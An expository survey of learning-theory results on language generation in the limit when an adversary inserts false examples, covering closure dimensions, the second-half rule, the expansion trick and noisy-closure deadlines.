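# How much contaminated or poisoned data a learned generator can tolerate

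## Generators, contaminated data and the formal game

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the web, to produce new text that resembles it. Some of the training text is wrong, some came from earlier models, and attackers may have planted some of it.

*Generation from Noisy Examples* (Raman and Raman, 2025) treats mathematically the question of how many bad examples a generator can receive and still work. A generator here is any procedure that reads a growing list of examples and must produce new valid ones. A language model is the practical case. Raman and Raman point out that developers often train language models on the outputs of other language models, which may contain hallucinations (fluent but false statements), and that attackers can poison a dataset.

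Contamination, or bad data, has several origins, and the origin affects how to measure it. Honest errors include misspellings, outdated facts and code that does not run. Nobody selects them with a particular model in mind, so a percentage describes them fairly well. Text written by models can repeat the same mistake many times, and some of it may be the generator's own earlier output. Repeated training on such text can cause model collapse, a loss of quality or variety. In a poisoning attack, someone plants text, choosing its wording and quantity to produce a particular effect. The attacker's main constraint is the number of documents they can insert, which may be a tiny percentage of the data. Data can also be incomplete. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, note that web-scale training sets remain full of errors, repetitions and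 invalid code after extensive cleaning, and that no dataset can contain every correct statement.

The formal theory treats all these sources of contamination alike. It assumes that an adversary chooses the data in the worst way the rules allow, so a guarantee that holds against the adversary also holds for accidental errors. This makes the theory pessimistic, because an impossibility result may depend on an ordering of the data that no accident would produce.

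### The game

Every result about contaminated data uses a modified version of the clean-data game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the programs that compile, and everything outside the set is invalid. The theory doesn't depend on grammar, so sets of whole numbers work equally well as examples.

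1. Both players have the same collection of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The list may go on forever, but every language has a definite position in it, which is what mathematicians mean by a countable collection.
2. The adversary secretly picks one of the candidates as the target language, K.
3. At each step the adversary shows one string from K. It may use any order and may repeat itself, but every string in K must turn up at some finite step.
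4. After each example the generator outputs a string that it has not yet received. Nobody tells it whether the string was valid.

The generator succeeds if, from some finite step onward, all its outputs are unseen strings from K. It may make any number of mistakes before that. The languages must be infinite because the generator would otherwise run out of new strings. The generator can check whether a given string belongs to L₇, for example, but not whether it belongs to K, because it isn't given K's position in the list.

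Two assumptions make the game easier for the generator. It has a list of languages that is certain to contain the target, and it has no deadline. The first assumption is weaker than it sounds because, as Mehrotra and colleagues remark, the list can include every language whose strings some computer program could print one by one. The missing deadline is the more serious idealisation, because a generator that is proven to succeed eventually may still take longer than any real training run.

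However, the game gives the generator no statistical regularities to rely on. Language models are usually explained as estimating which words are likely to follow which. Kleinberg and Mullainathan claimed that generation is possible without such estimates, even when an adversary arranges the examples as unhelpfully as possible. They did not dispute that language models use these estimates or that doing so is sensible. They also extended the result to prompts, where the output must begin with a string the adversary supplies, provided that every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of the prompt.

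### Naming a language and generating from it

The game adapts one that E. Mark Gold studied in 1967, which has the same set-up but a harder task. After each example the learner must name the target language, and it succeeds if its answer is correct from some finite step onward. Gold proved that this is impossible for some quite simple collections of languages, including the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

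Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the difficulty with arithmetic progressions. Their collection contains every progression that starts at some integer and climbs in equal steps, along with every progression that runs in both directions. The adversary begins with 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps counting. A successful learner must eventually answer "all integers from 0 up", because that may be the target. As soon as it does, the adversary shows −1 and resumes counting upward where it left off. The learner must now eventually answer "all integers from −1 up", and then the adversary shows −2. If this goes on forever, the adversary has listed every integer, so the target was the set of all integers and the learner has been wrong infinitely many times.

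Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly which collections avoid this problem. Each language must have a finite "tell-tale" subset that is not contained in any other language in the collection that is a proper subset of that language. The set of all integers has no tell-tale among the progressions, because any finite set of integers is contained in the progression that starts at its smallest member and goes up by ones, which is a proper subset of the integers. Few interesting infinite collections meet Angluin's condition.

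Generating from the same collection is easy. Suppose the examples so far are 5 and 8. The target may increase in steps of 1 or 3 and may start at 5 or below, but every progression that contains both 5 and 8 also contains 11, 14, 17 and so on. The generator can therefore output 11 without identifying which progression the adversary picked.

A candidate language is consistent with the examples if it contains all of them. The closure of the examples is the set of strings that every consistent candidate shares, which here is {5, 8, 11, 14, …}. Any unseen string in the closure is safe to output, because the target is one of the consistent candidates. If the next example is 9, the only progressions left are those that increase by one, and the closure grows to {5, 6, 7, 8, …}. With clean data the closure can never shrink, because each new example can only remove candidates, and those that remain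 still share every string already in the closure. *Private Uniform Language Generation* (2026) lists this property among its preliminaries.

The closure can also be useless. Kleinberg and Mullainathan take the upward progressions again and attach to each one an arbitrary finite set of extra integers, which then count as valid members of the language. Any finite set of examples might consist entirely of extras, so the closure contains only the examples. A cruder rule works here. The generator takes the two largest examples, i < j, and outputs j + (j − i). This is a guess outside the closure and may be wrong at first, but eventually i and j both exceed every extra, so they come from the progression and the output does too.

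A generator can't succeed on every collection by working down the list, generating from L₁ until an example contradicts it, then from L₂, and so on. This method fails whenever a language that strictly contains the target comes earlier in the list. No example from the target contradicts the larger language, so the generator never moves past it and may keep producing strings outside the target.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem is that a working rule exists for every countable collection. Their generator looks for what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it is consistent with the examples and lies inside every consistent language that precedes it in the list. At step t the generator takes the last critical language among the first t and outputs an unseen string from it. To see why this works, suppose the target sits at position 50. Some of the 49 languages before it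 fail to contain the whole target, and each of those lacks at least one target string. The adversary has to show that string sooner or later, and the language then drops out. After a finite time, then, every surviving predecessor contains the target, which makes the target critical. Any critical language further down the list lies inside the target, so whichever one the generator uses, its output is valid. (It may be drawing on a narrower and narrower part of the target as it goes. Nothing in the game demands variety.)

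### Three standards of success

"From some finite step onward" leaves open what the waiting time may depend on. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, separated three standards, here from strictest to loosest:

- Uniform generation: a single number of distinct examples is enough for the whole collection, whatever the target and whatever the order.
- Non-uniform generation: the number of distinct examples may depend on the target, but the adversary cannot raise it by choosing a nasty order.
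- Generation in the limit: the waiting time may depend on both the target and the order.

The count is of distinct examples because the adversary could otherwise show one string a million times.

A collection can be generated uniformly exactly when its closure dimension is finite. Li and colleagues define this dimension as the largest number of distinct examples whose closure is finite. If the dimension is a finite number d, any d + 1 distinct examples have an infinite closure, so the generator never runs out of valid strings. If the dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough. The adversary can choose at least that many examples with a finite closure and show the generator the whole closure. Some language consistent with those examples then lacks whatever new string the generator outputs, and the adversary makes that language the target. The plain arithmetic progressions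 have closure dimension 1, because the closure of the single example 5 contains only 5, while the closure of any two examples contains an infinite progression. Two examples are therefore enough for generation, even though no learner can reliably identify the languages in this collection.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that finite collections always meet the uniform standard. Let m be the largest finite number of strings that any group of languages in the collection shares. After m + 1 distinct examples, the languages consistent with them share at least m + 1 strings. No finite intersection is that large, so the closure is infinite.

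The three standards are different. To show that the first two differ, Li and colleagues cut the positive integers into blocks of growing length, {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on. Each language consists of one block together with either all the even negative integers or all the odd ones. If an adversary shows only a complete block of 1,000 numbers, both languages containing that block remain possible, and they share nothing outside it. For any fixed number of examples, there is a longer block, so uniform generation is impossible. But if the target contains the 1,000-number block, any 1,001 distinct examples must include a negative number, which shows whether the language contains the even or the odd negatives.

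Only an uncountable collection of languages, one too large to put in a list, can separate non-uniform generation from generation in the limit. In Li and colleagues' example, one language is the set of positive integers, and each of the others contains zero, all the negative integers and an arbitrary set of positive ones. The generator outputs positive integers until it receives a number that is zero or below, and from then on it outputs only such numbers. This eventually succeeds, but the adversary can delay showing the first such number arbitrarily long, and Li and colleagues prove that no generator can avoid this problem.

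The two stricter standards require only enough distinct valid examples, so the adversary no longer has to show every string in the target. Once the generator has passed its threshold, its outputs are valid, so feeding them back to it as examples does no harm. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) uses these clean-data guarantees as the baseline for its results on generators that are fed their own outputs.

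### The intersection algorithm

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator does not meet the non-uniform standard. Consider a list that starts like this:

- L₁: the positive multiples of 2
- L₂: the positive multiples of 3
- L₃: the numbers 6 and 12, together with 1, 7, 13, 19 and so on in steps of six

Suppose the target is L₂ and the adversary starts with 6, 12, 18, 24 and other multiples of six. Both L₁ and L₂ remain consistent with these examples. L₂ is not critical because it does not lie inside L₁, so the generator works from L₁ and outputs 2, which is invalid. It keeps making such mistakes until an odd multiple of three appears, which the adversary can delay for a million examples.

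Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found a generator without this weakness. They proved that every countable collection allows non-uniform generation, which Li and colleagues established independently. In Mehrotra and colleagues' simplified version, step n of the algorithm takes the first n languages in the list and discards any that are inconsistent with the examples. It then intersects the remaining languages in order, stopping just before the intersection would become finite, and outputs any unseen string from that intersection.

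In the example above, the generator intersects L₁ with L₂, gets the multiples of six, and outputs one that the adversary has not shown. This output is valid whether the target is L₁ or L₂, so the generator does not need to determine which one it is.

To prove that this always works, suppose the target is at position z in the list. Among the first z languages, consider every group that includes the target and has only finitely many strings in common, and let m be the size of the largest such intersection, or zero if there is none. There are finitely many groups, so m is finite, and it depends only on the target and the list, not on the order of the examples. Once the generator has received at least m + 1 distinct examples, and at least z, the target is under consideration, and with clean data it is always consistent. The intersection of all the consistent languages from the top of the list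 down to the target contains every example, so it has at least m + 1 members and, by the definition of m, must be infinite. The run of intersections therefore reaches at least the target. From there on, the intersection is an infinite subset of the target, so every output is valid.

L₃ shows why there is a waiting time. Suppose the adversary shows 6, then 12, then 12 again. All three languages are consistent with these examples, but adding L₃ to the intersection would leave only {6, 12}, so the generator stops at L₂ and outputs 18. That is a mistake if the target is L₃. But the adversary must eventually show one of the remaining strings in L₃ (1, 7, 13 and so on), and any one of them eliminates both L₁ and L₂. Here m is 2, and three distinct examples are enough in any order.

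Charikar and Pabbaraju's own version is the same except that it skips any language that would make the intersection finite and continues down the list, instead of stopping. They prove the same waiting time by the same reasoning.

The algorithm has to determine whether an intersection is infinite, and no finite number of questions about individual strings can settle that. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that no single deterministic algorithm limited to such questions can generate non-uniformly from every collection, even if each collection has only two languages. If the two languages share infinitely many strings, the algorithm should search for a new shared one, but if they share only finitely many, that search might never end, and the algorithm should instead wait for an example that rules one language out. An algorithm that cannot tell which case it is in will either search forever or commit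 to an answer that the adversary can make wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator needs only questions about individual strings, but the adversary can prolong its waiting time. The clean-data theorem for non-uniform generation therefore establishes that a suitable rule exists, but does not supply a program that could be run on an arbitrary collection.

Both algorithms also require the target to stay consistent with the examples, and a single bad example makes it inconsistent. Suppose the target is L₂, the multiples of three, and the stream is 6, 12, 7. The 7 eliminates both L₁ and L₂, leaving only L₃, so the generator starts to output numbers such as 13, none of which is valid. When 9 arrives, it eliminates L₃ too, and no candidate is left. Further valid examples cannot help because the generator never reinstates a language. Raman and Raman showed that a different algorithm can tolerate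 any finite number of such insertions for every countable collection of languages.

Proofs of this kind cover every target in the collection and every order of examples, which no experiment could do, but they apply to idealised generators with unlimited time. Experiments can show how a given amount of bad text affects a real model, but only for the models, amounts and attacks that researchers have tried. Neither method shows how much bad text real training sets contain. Finding that out requires measuring the data, which doesn't show how the bad text affects a model.

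## Proofs that a finite number of false examples can be tolerated

Raman and Raman modified the clean-data game to let the adversary insert false examples. The adversary still picks a target language K and must show every string in it, but it also chooses a finite noise level n and may insert up to n false examples anywhere in the stream. The generator is not told n or which examples are false, and the criterion for success is unchanged.

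This section covers the insertion model, in which the adversary adds false examples without removing any valid ones. The number of false examples is finite but has no upper bound, and the adversary can delay the last one for as long as it likes, so the generator can never be sure that the remaining examples are all valid. Repeating a false example doesn't help the adversary, because the generator can ignore duplicates. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2025) shows that repeats don't change which collections a generator can handle, and therefore allows only distinct strings.

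The model predates the study of generation. Researchers who followed Gold in asking when a learner can identify a language worked with "noisy texts", which contain every string of the target language and finitely many strings from outside it. Raman and Raman cite Schäfer (1985), Fulk and Jain (1989) and Stephan (1997), among others, for this work. Jain (1994) allowed infinitely many false examples but limited their density.

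False examples can make it impossible for a learner to identify the target language. Suppose the collection contains the set of even numbers and also the set consisting of 7 and the even numbers. A stream of all the even numbers and one 7 could come from either language, with 7 false in the first case and valid in the second, so no learner can tell which is the target. A generator can succeed without knowing the target, because it can output unseen even numbers, which are valid in both cases.

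Even so, a generator built for clean data can fail badly. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a case in which two false examples make the intersection algorithm fail permanently. The target K, first on the list, is the set of positive integers. The languages L₁, L₂ and so on follow it, where Lᵢ contains −1 and −2, the positive integers below i, and every integer from −100 downward. The adversary shows −2, −1, and then the positive integers in order. The first example eliminates K. From the second step on, exactly one of the languages under consideration contains all the examples, and its unseen strings are all −100 or lower, so every output is outside K. The generator can't detect the failure because it still has a candidate consistent with the data.

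### The second-half rule

If the adversary inserts only finitely many false examples, there is a last one. Raman and Raman use this fact to build a generator that relies only on the more recent half of the data. At each step, it counts the distinct examples so far, takes the latest stretch containing half that many distinct examples (rounded down), and runs a generator designed for clean data on that stretch alone.

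Suppose all the examples are distinct and the last false one is at position 400. At step 798 the rule keeps the latest 399 examples, from positions 400 to 798, which still include the false one. At step 799 it keeps the examples from positions 401 to 799, which are all valid. The first position kept never moves backward, so every later step keeps only valid examples. The number of examples kept also grows, so if the clean-data generator needs 1,000 distinct examples for this target, it has them by step 2,000.

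The clean-data generator must be non-uniform, because the later half leaves out valid strings that the adversary showed earlier, and a generator that succeeds only in the limit may need them. Suppose the collection consists only of L₁, the positive multiples of 2, and L₂, the positive multiples of 3, with L₂ as the target. As before, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator outputs 2 until it receives an odd multiple of 3. Suppose also that the adversary puts the odd multiples of 3 at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and fills every other position with multiples of 6. There are no false examples, and every multiple of 3 eventually appears. But the later half contains only multiples of 6 from step 20 to step 99, again from step 200 to step 999, and so on. Each time, the generator goes back to outputting 2, so it makes infinitely many mistakes.

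A non-uniform generator avoids this. Bai and colleagues proved that it works unchanged even if the adversary omits infinitely many valid strings, as long as infinitely many remain. Any finite list of valid strings could begin a complete listing of the target. The generator's guarantee covers every complete listing, so it also covers the finite list once that list is long enough.

The clean-data generator receives only the later half, so it may output a string that the adversary showed in the earlier half. Raman and Raman handle such repeats by adding the repeated string to the generator's examples and running it again. With the same two languages and the same target, suppose the stream is 6, 12, 7, 9, 15, 3. The only false example is 7, and at step 6 the later half is 9, 15, 3. These numbers eliminate L₁, and the intersection algorithm might then output 6, the smallest multiple of three that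 it has not received. The adversary has already shown 6, so the generator adds it to the three examples and tries again. It gets 12, which the adversary has also shown, so it adds 12, gets 18, and outputs 18.

Feeding these outputs back in is safe. Once the later half is clean and long enough, every candidate is valid, so the clean-data generator only receives more valid examples. The process must end because each rejected candidate is a different string from the earlier half, which is finite. Candidates may be invalid before the later half is clean, but the game allows mistakes at that stage.

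Since every countable collection has a non-uniform generator, every countable collection can be generated despite any finite number of false examples. But the waiting time depends on where the last false example falls. One false example at position 1,000,000 keeps the later half of the examples seen so far contaminated until step 1,999,999. In a finite dataset with false examples scattered through to the end, the later half might never be clean.

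### The expansion trick

Mehrotra and colleagues expand the collection of languages instead of changing the data. They add every language that can be made from one of the original languages by adding a finite set of strings, A, and removing a finite set of strings, B. Suppose the target is the set of even numbers and the adversary inserts 7 and 9. The resulting stream is a clean listing of a different language, the even numbers with 7 and 9 added. Because the expanded collection contains that language, an ordinary clean-data generator can handle the stream.

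This enlarges the collection but leaves it countable. The finite sets of strings can be listed, starting with those that use only the first string, then those that use only the first two, and so on. Each altered language is determined by the original language's position in the collection, the set A and the set B. There are countably many choices for each of these, so there are countably many altered languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem therefore applies to the enlarged collection.

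The generator will eventually output only unseen strings from the altered language. In the example, the only invalid strings in that language are 7 and 9. The adversary will have shown both after a finite number of steps, and neither is unseen after that, so the generator eventually outputs only even numbers.

The generator may therefore work from the contaminated language, which includes the errors. It avoids repeating them only because the game requires new strings. A language model has no such requirement and can repeat a false sentence from its training data.

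The same argument covers a finite number of omissions, because the alterations include removals. Mehrotra and colleagues also give a version that only adds strings. Combined with a clean-data generator that can handle infinitely many omissions, this version tolerates those omissions together with any finite number of false examples.

The expansion trick also answered Raman and Raman's open question of whether an algorithm could tolerate finitely many false examples using only membership queries, such as "does L₇ contain this string?" The second-half rule doesn't provide such an algorithm, because it needs a non-uniform generator, and for some collections membership queries alone are not enough to build one.

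Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator works with membership queries alone, and these are easy to answer for an altered language. The answer is yes if the string is in A, no if it is in B, and otherwise the same as for the original language.

The resulting algorithm can be extremely slow. At step t, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator considers only the first t languages, so its guarantee can't begin until the altered target is among them. There are more than 8 trillion ways to add five of the first 1,000 invalid strings to a single language, so in any ordering, some of those altered languages must come after position 8 trillion.

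### The noisy closure

With both the second-half rule and the expansion trick, the adversary can lengthen the wait by reordering the examples. Raman and Raman extended the idea of closure to get a deadline that does not depend on the order.

A language is consistent with a set of examples at noise level n if it contains all but at most n of them. The noisy closure at level n is the set of strings that all these languages share. If the adversary has inserted at most n false examples, the target is one of the consistent languages, so every unseen string in the noisy closure is safe to output. The noisy closure at level 0 is the ordinary closure. As n increases, more languages can be consistent, so the noisy closure stays the same or shrinks.

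The Noisy Closure dimension at level n is the size of the largest set of distinct examples that leaves at least one consistent language and has a finite noisy closure at that level. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, the dimension is infinite.

Raman and Raman prove that a collection allows what they call uniform noise-dependent generation exactly when its Noisy Closure dimension is finite at every noise level. In this kind of generation, every output is valid after a certain number of distinct examples, and that number is the same for every target and order. It may be larger for larger n, but the generator still doesn't know n.

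Suppose the dimension is finite at every noise level. If the noise level n is known, the generator can wait until it has more distinct examples than the dimension at level n. The noisy closure is then infinite, and the generator can keep choosing unseen strings from it. If n is unknown, the generator uses the highest noise level for which it has enough examples, up to a limit set by the step number. It eventually has enough examples for n, and from then on it uses a level of at least n. Using a level above n does no harm, because the noisy closure is still infinite and lies inside the target.

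Now suppose the dimension is infinite at some level n. For any proposed deadline, the adversary can find a set of at least that many examples whose noisy closure is finite. It shows this set, followed by any remaining strings in the noisy closure. The generator's next new string must lie outside the noisy closure, so some language consistent at level n does not contain it. The adversary makes that language the target. The generator has then made a mistake after the deadline, and the adversary has used at most n false examples.

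Li and Zhang (2026) simplified the condition in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* by proving that if the dimension is finite at level 1, it is finite at every level. For any level i of 2 or more, if the dimension is at least k² at level i, it is at least k at level i − 1. For example, if the dimension is 3 at level 1, it is at most 15 at level 2.

Their proof starts with k² examples whose noisy closure at level i is finite. It divides them into k groups of k so that every group has a consistent language at level i − 1. If one of the groups has a finite noisy closure at level i − 1, that group is the required set of k examples. If none does, the proof picks a different string from each group's noisy closure. A language consistent with the original examples at level i lacks at most i of them, so it can lack i or more from at most one group. It must contain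 the strings picked from all the other groups. It therefore lacks at most one of the k picked strings, so it is consistent with them at level 1 and hence at level i − 1. The noisy closure of the picked strings then lies inside the original finite one, so these k strings are the required set.

The dimension is not finite for every collection. In some infinite collections, a single false example is enough to rule out any fixed deadline.

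### How many examples are enough

Suppose a collection has two languages. One contains the positive even numbers, and the other contains the positive odd numbers and the number 2. They share only the number 2. If only one language is consistent at level n, the noisy closure is that entire language, which is infinite. The noisy closure is finite only when both are consistent.

The even numbers remain consistent with the data if at most n examples are odd. The odd numbers plus 2 remain consistent if at most n examples are even numbers other than 2. The largest set that keeps both consistent therefore contains n odd numbers, n even numbers other than 2, and 2. The dimension is therefore 2n + 1, and 2n + 2 distinct examples are enough, which is 12 for n = 5 and 502 for n = 250.

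A majority vote meets this deadline. The generator ignores 2, counts the remaining even and odd examples, and outputs a number from the language with more support. Of 12 distinct examples, at least 11 are not 2. If at most five are false, at least six of those 11 support the target. Eleven examples would not be enough, because the adversary could show five odd numbers, five even numbers above 2, and 2. Either language could then be the target, and the two have no unseen number in common.

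The false examples can make up almost half of the data at the deadline, as with 5 of 12 in one case and 250 of 502 in the other. But the deadline has to grow with n, because an adversary that is allowed 250 false examples can make the first 12 all false. Raman and Raman proved that a single deadline can cover every target and every noise level only if all the languages share infinitely many strings, in which case the generator can output those and ignore the examples. Bai and colleagues extended this to deadlines that may depend on the target but not on the noise level, and showed that such deadlines exist for a collection exactly when a generator could succeed on it without receiving any examples.

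For any finite collection, Raman and Raman bound the dimension by counting. Let q be the number of languages, and let d be the largest finite number of strings shared by any group of them, or zero if no group shares finitely many. Suppose the generator has at least nq + d + 1 distinct examples. Each language that is consistent at level n lacks at most n of them, so at most nq examples are missing from one or more of these languages, and at least d + 1 belong to all of them. By the definition of d, languages that share more than d strings share infinitely many, so the noisy closure is infinite.

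The Noisy Closure dimension at level n is therefore below nq + d + 1, and that many distinct examples are enough. In the example with even and odd numbers, q is 2 and d is 1, so the formula gives 2n + 2, exactly the number needed. For ten languages with d = 1,000, it gives 1,051 examples when n is 5 and 3,501 when n is 250. Each additional false example adds at most q to the number of examples needed, but the actual increase may be much smaller. If no two of the languages share any strings, the dimension is 2n, so 2n + 1 examples are enough however many languages there are.

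Raman and Raman extend the result to infinite lists by using longer and longer initial parts. The generator finds the largest j, again up to a limit set by the step number, for which it has more examples than the Noisy Closure dimension of the first j languages at level j. It then outputs an unseen string from their noisy closure at that level. Once j is at least both n and the target's position in the list, every output is valid.

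This gives a deadline for every target in every countable collection. Let J be the larger of n and the target's position. The bound for finite collections implies that J² + d + 1 distinct examples are enough, where d now refers to the first J languages. For a target at position 50, that is 2,501 + d examples if five are false and 62,501 + d if 250 are. The adversary can't postpone this deadline by holding back a false example, as it can with the second-half rule.

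Raman and Raman remark that, among countable collections, noisy generation "comes for free". Noise doesn't change which of these collections a generator can handle, but it may sharply increase the number of examples the generator needs.

### What "tolerated" means

In all these theorems, tolerating false examples means eventually producing only valid output. Generation in the limit sets no bound on the number of errors before that point. Even a theorem that sets a deadline for the errors to stop may allow one at every step before it. For example, suppose a generator must choose between the even and the odd numbers, and it goes with whichever has appeared more often in the examples. An adversary with 250 false examples can make all of its first 501 outputs wrong if the adversary knows how the generator breaks ties.

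Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) point out in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that the time of the last mistake can also be a poor guide to the total number of mistakes. Suppose two languages share exactly a million strings, and the adversary shows all of these first, with no false examples. The generator can safely output shared strings until they run out. It then has to guess, and the adversary can make the guess wrong, so the generator's only mistake comes after a million examples.

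For clean data and a collection of q languages, Kleinberg and colleagues give a generator that makes at most log₂ q mistakes in total, rounded down, which is nine for 1,000 languages. Each language starts with a weight of 1. The generator outputs an unseen string for which the languages containing it have the greatest combined weight. When the next example arrives, the generator removes every language that lacks it and doubles the weight of any remaining language that lacks the generator's last output. Each mistake therefore doubles the target language's weight, and because the total weight never rises above q, there can be at most log₂ q mistakes. A false example would cause the generator to remove the target. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their approach to streams with false examples, where the limit on mistakes rises with the amount of noise.

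On infinite lists of languages, making few mistakes can conflict with finishing early. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a generator for clean data that makes at most 30 mistakes when the target is the thousandth language. But they construct a collection on which any generator matching the best known waiting times must make mistakes whose number grows in proportion to the target's position on the list.

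The proofs also don't cover efficient training. Their generators search through lists of languages, whereas developers train a language model by adjusting its numerical parameters. The noisy-closure generator has a deadline but needs more than membership queries, while the expansion trick needs only membership queries but has no deadline that holds for every order. Charikar and Pabbaraju's impossibility result for clean data rules out a deterministic algorithm that meets a deadline using only membership queries on every countable collection.

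## Proofs that a single false example can matter

For countable collections of languages, a generator can tolerate any finite number of false examples, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the target language. When the data are clean, some collections have a fixed number of examples that is enough for every language in them. Raman and Raman found that with a single false example, there may no longer be such a number. Later work found uncountable collections for which a single false example makes generation impossible.

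### A collection built from primes

The strings in Raman and Raman's example are the prime numbers and the negatives of their powers. The family of 7 consists of 7, −7, −49, −343 and so on, and every other prime has a family of the same form. The collection has one language for each prime, which contains every string outside that prime's family. The language for 7, for instance, contains 2, −4 and −121, but not 7 or −49. The collection is countable because there are countably many primes.

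With clean data, the generator needs only one example. If 7 or −49 appears, the target cannot be the language that lacks the family of 7. Every other language contains that whole family, so the generator can output its members forever without identifying which family the target lacks.

If one example may be false, the adversary can show the first 1,000 primes, from 2 to 7,919, without ruling out any language in the collection, because each language lacks at most one of them. No string belongs to every language, so the noisy closure is empty and any output can be wrong. If the generator outputs −49, the adversary chooses the language that lacks the family of 7, which makes the 7 it showed the false example. If the generator outputs 7,927, the next prime, the adversary chooses the language that lacks that prime's family, and all 1,000 examples were valid. The same argument works for any finite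 number of primes, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

This works as long as the adversary has not shown two members of the same family. If 7 and −7 had both appeared, two of the examples would be missing from the language without that family. A generator designed for at most one false example could then rule that language out and safely output −49. The adversary must eventually show a second member of some family, because it must show every string in the target, but it can delay this for any finite number of steps.

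### A signal that one false example can fake

Raman and Raman also asked whether false examples could ever make generation in the limit impossible for a collection that allows it with clean data. Bai and colleagues proved that one false example can do so. By Raman and Raman's theorem, any such collection must be uncountable. Theirs contains two types of language, both made up of integers:

- An upward language contains 0 and every integer from some point up.
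- A downward language lacks 0 and contains every negative integer.

Beyond these requirements, a language may contain any set of other integers, so the collection is uncountable. For example, one upward language consists of 0, −5, 12 and every integer from 1,000 up, and one downward language consists of the negative integers and the primes.

With clean data, the generator can choose its outputs by checking whether 0 has appeared. It outputs new negative integers until it sees 0. If the target is a downward language, 0 never appears and these outputs are all valid. If the target is an upward language, 0 must appear at some finite step, and the generator then switches to larger and larger positive integers. Its outputs eventually pass the point beyond which the target contains every integer.

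An adversary with one false example can show 0 whatever the target is. No cleverer generator can get around this, because the adversary has a strategy much like the one that defeats a learner trying to name an arithmetic progression:

1. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps counting. The target may be the upward language of all integers from 0 up, so the generator must at some point output a larger integer that it has not received. Suppose it outputs 50 when the adversary has reached 20.
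2. The adversary shows −1 and resumes counting from 51, so 50 never appears. The examples now fit a different upward language, which consists of −1, the integers from 0 to 20, and every integer from 51 up. The generator must again output an unseen member. Suppose it outputs 90 when the adversary has reached 70.
3. The adversary shows −2, resumes from 91, and carries on like this forever.

If the generator ever stops producing positive numbers that it hasn't been shown, it fails on an upward language with clean data. Otherwise the adversary shows every negative integer, 0 and some of the positive integers. The target is then the downward language that contains all of these except 0, which is the only false example. This language lacks 50, 90 and all the later numbers that the generator produced and the adversary then skipped, so the generator has made infinitely many mistakes.

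Bai and colleagues extended this to any number of false examples by using more signals. For a collection that tolerates 250 false examples but not 251, they would use the 251 numbers from 0 to 250 as signals. Upward languages contain all of these numbers and downward languages contain none. The generator switches to positive integers only after it has received all 251, and an adversary limited to 250 false examples cannot fake them all.

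No generator can tolerate 251 false examples for this collection. If one could, it would still succeed when given the numbers from 0 to 250 before the adversary's first example, because these are all valid if the target is an upward language and are only 251 false examples if it is a downward one. It would therefore succeed even if the adversary's own examples contained no signals. But without the signals, the counting strategy defeats every generator without using any false examples. So for every number of false examples, there is a collection for which a generator can tolerate that many but not one more.

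The same collections are just as sensitive to omissions. With a single signal, an adversary whose target is an upward language can leave out 0. With 251 signals, a generator can tolerate 250 omissions by switching as soon as it receives any signal. To tolerate up to 100 false examples and up to 150 omissions, it can switch once it has received 101 signals, since an upward target will produce at least that many and a downward target will produce at most 100.

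Many uncountable collections tolerate false examples much better than this. One contains every set of positive integers that includes all the even numbers or all the odd numbers. A generator can check how far the examples cover the even numbers without a gap, starting from 2, do the same for the odd numbers from 1, and continue whichever run is longer. If the target contains all the even numbers, the even run grows without end. The odd run stops at the first odd number that never appears, unless the adversary inserts every odd number that the target lacks. In that case the target lacks only finitely many odd numbers, and once they have all appeared, further odd outputs are valid too. Raman and Raman proved that this method works whenever a collection splits into finitely many groups and the languages in each group share infinitely many strings. The upward languages do not form such a group,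 because each can start its unbroken run at a different point.

Raman and Raman's second-half rule gives another guarantee for any collection, countable or not, that has a non-uniform generator for clean data. One false example can therefore make generation in the limit impossible only for collections where the adversary could already delay success on clean data by reordering the examples. In Bai and colleagues' collection, the adversary does this by holding back the 0.

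### When the number of false examples is unknown

Bai and colleagues showed that for some uncountable collections, a generator must be given the number of false examples in advance, which is unnecessary for countable collections. In their example, an upward language consists of every integer from some starting point of 0 or higher. A downward language contains every negative integer and any selection of the nonnegative ones.

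Suppose the generator is told that at most 250 examples will be false. It outputs larger and larger positive integers until it has received all the numbers from −1 to −251, and then it switches to negative integers. If the target is an upward language, all negative integers are false, so at most 250 of them can appear and the generator never switches. If the target is a downward language, all 251 numbers must eventually appear, so the generator switches. The generator needs only an upper limit on the number of false examples, not the exact number.

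Without a limit on the number of false examples, the generator fails. The adversary counts up from 0 as before. Each time the generator outputs a new positive integer, the adversary shows the next negative integer and resumes counting beyond the generator's output. Suppose it has shown the integers from 0 to 20, then −1, and is about to resume from 51. The target could be the upward language that starts at 51, in which case all 22 examples so far are false. A generator that must tolerate any finite number of false examples has to allow for this, so it eventually outputs another large positive integer, and the adversary repeats the process.

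When this goes on forever, the strings the adversary has shown make up a downward language, which the adversary can declare to be the target. All the examples were then true, but the generator still made infinitely many mistakes because it had to allow for an unlimited number of false ones.

### One false example or any finite number

Bai and colleagues' hierarchy, in which each additional false example can matter, applies to generation in the limit. Li and Zhang found a different pattern for uniform and non-uniform generation, where the adversary cannot extend the deadline by reordering the examples. Under these standards, the first false example can still cause failure, but a collection that tolerates one false example tolerates any finite number.

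Li and Zhang show the effect of the first false example with a grid that has infinitely many columns, each infinitely tall. Each cell is a string, and a language is any non-empty set of complete columns. With clean data, the generator needs only one example. If that example comes from column 7, every string in column 7 is valid, so the generator can keep producing strings from that column.

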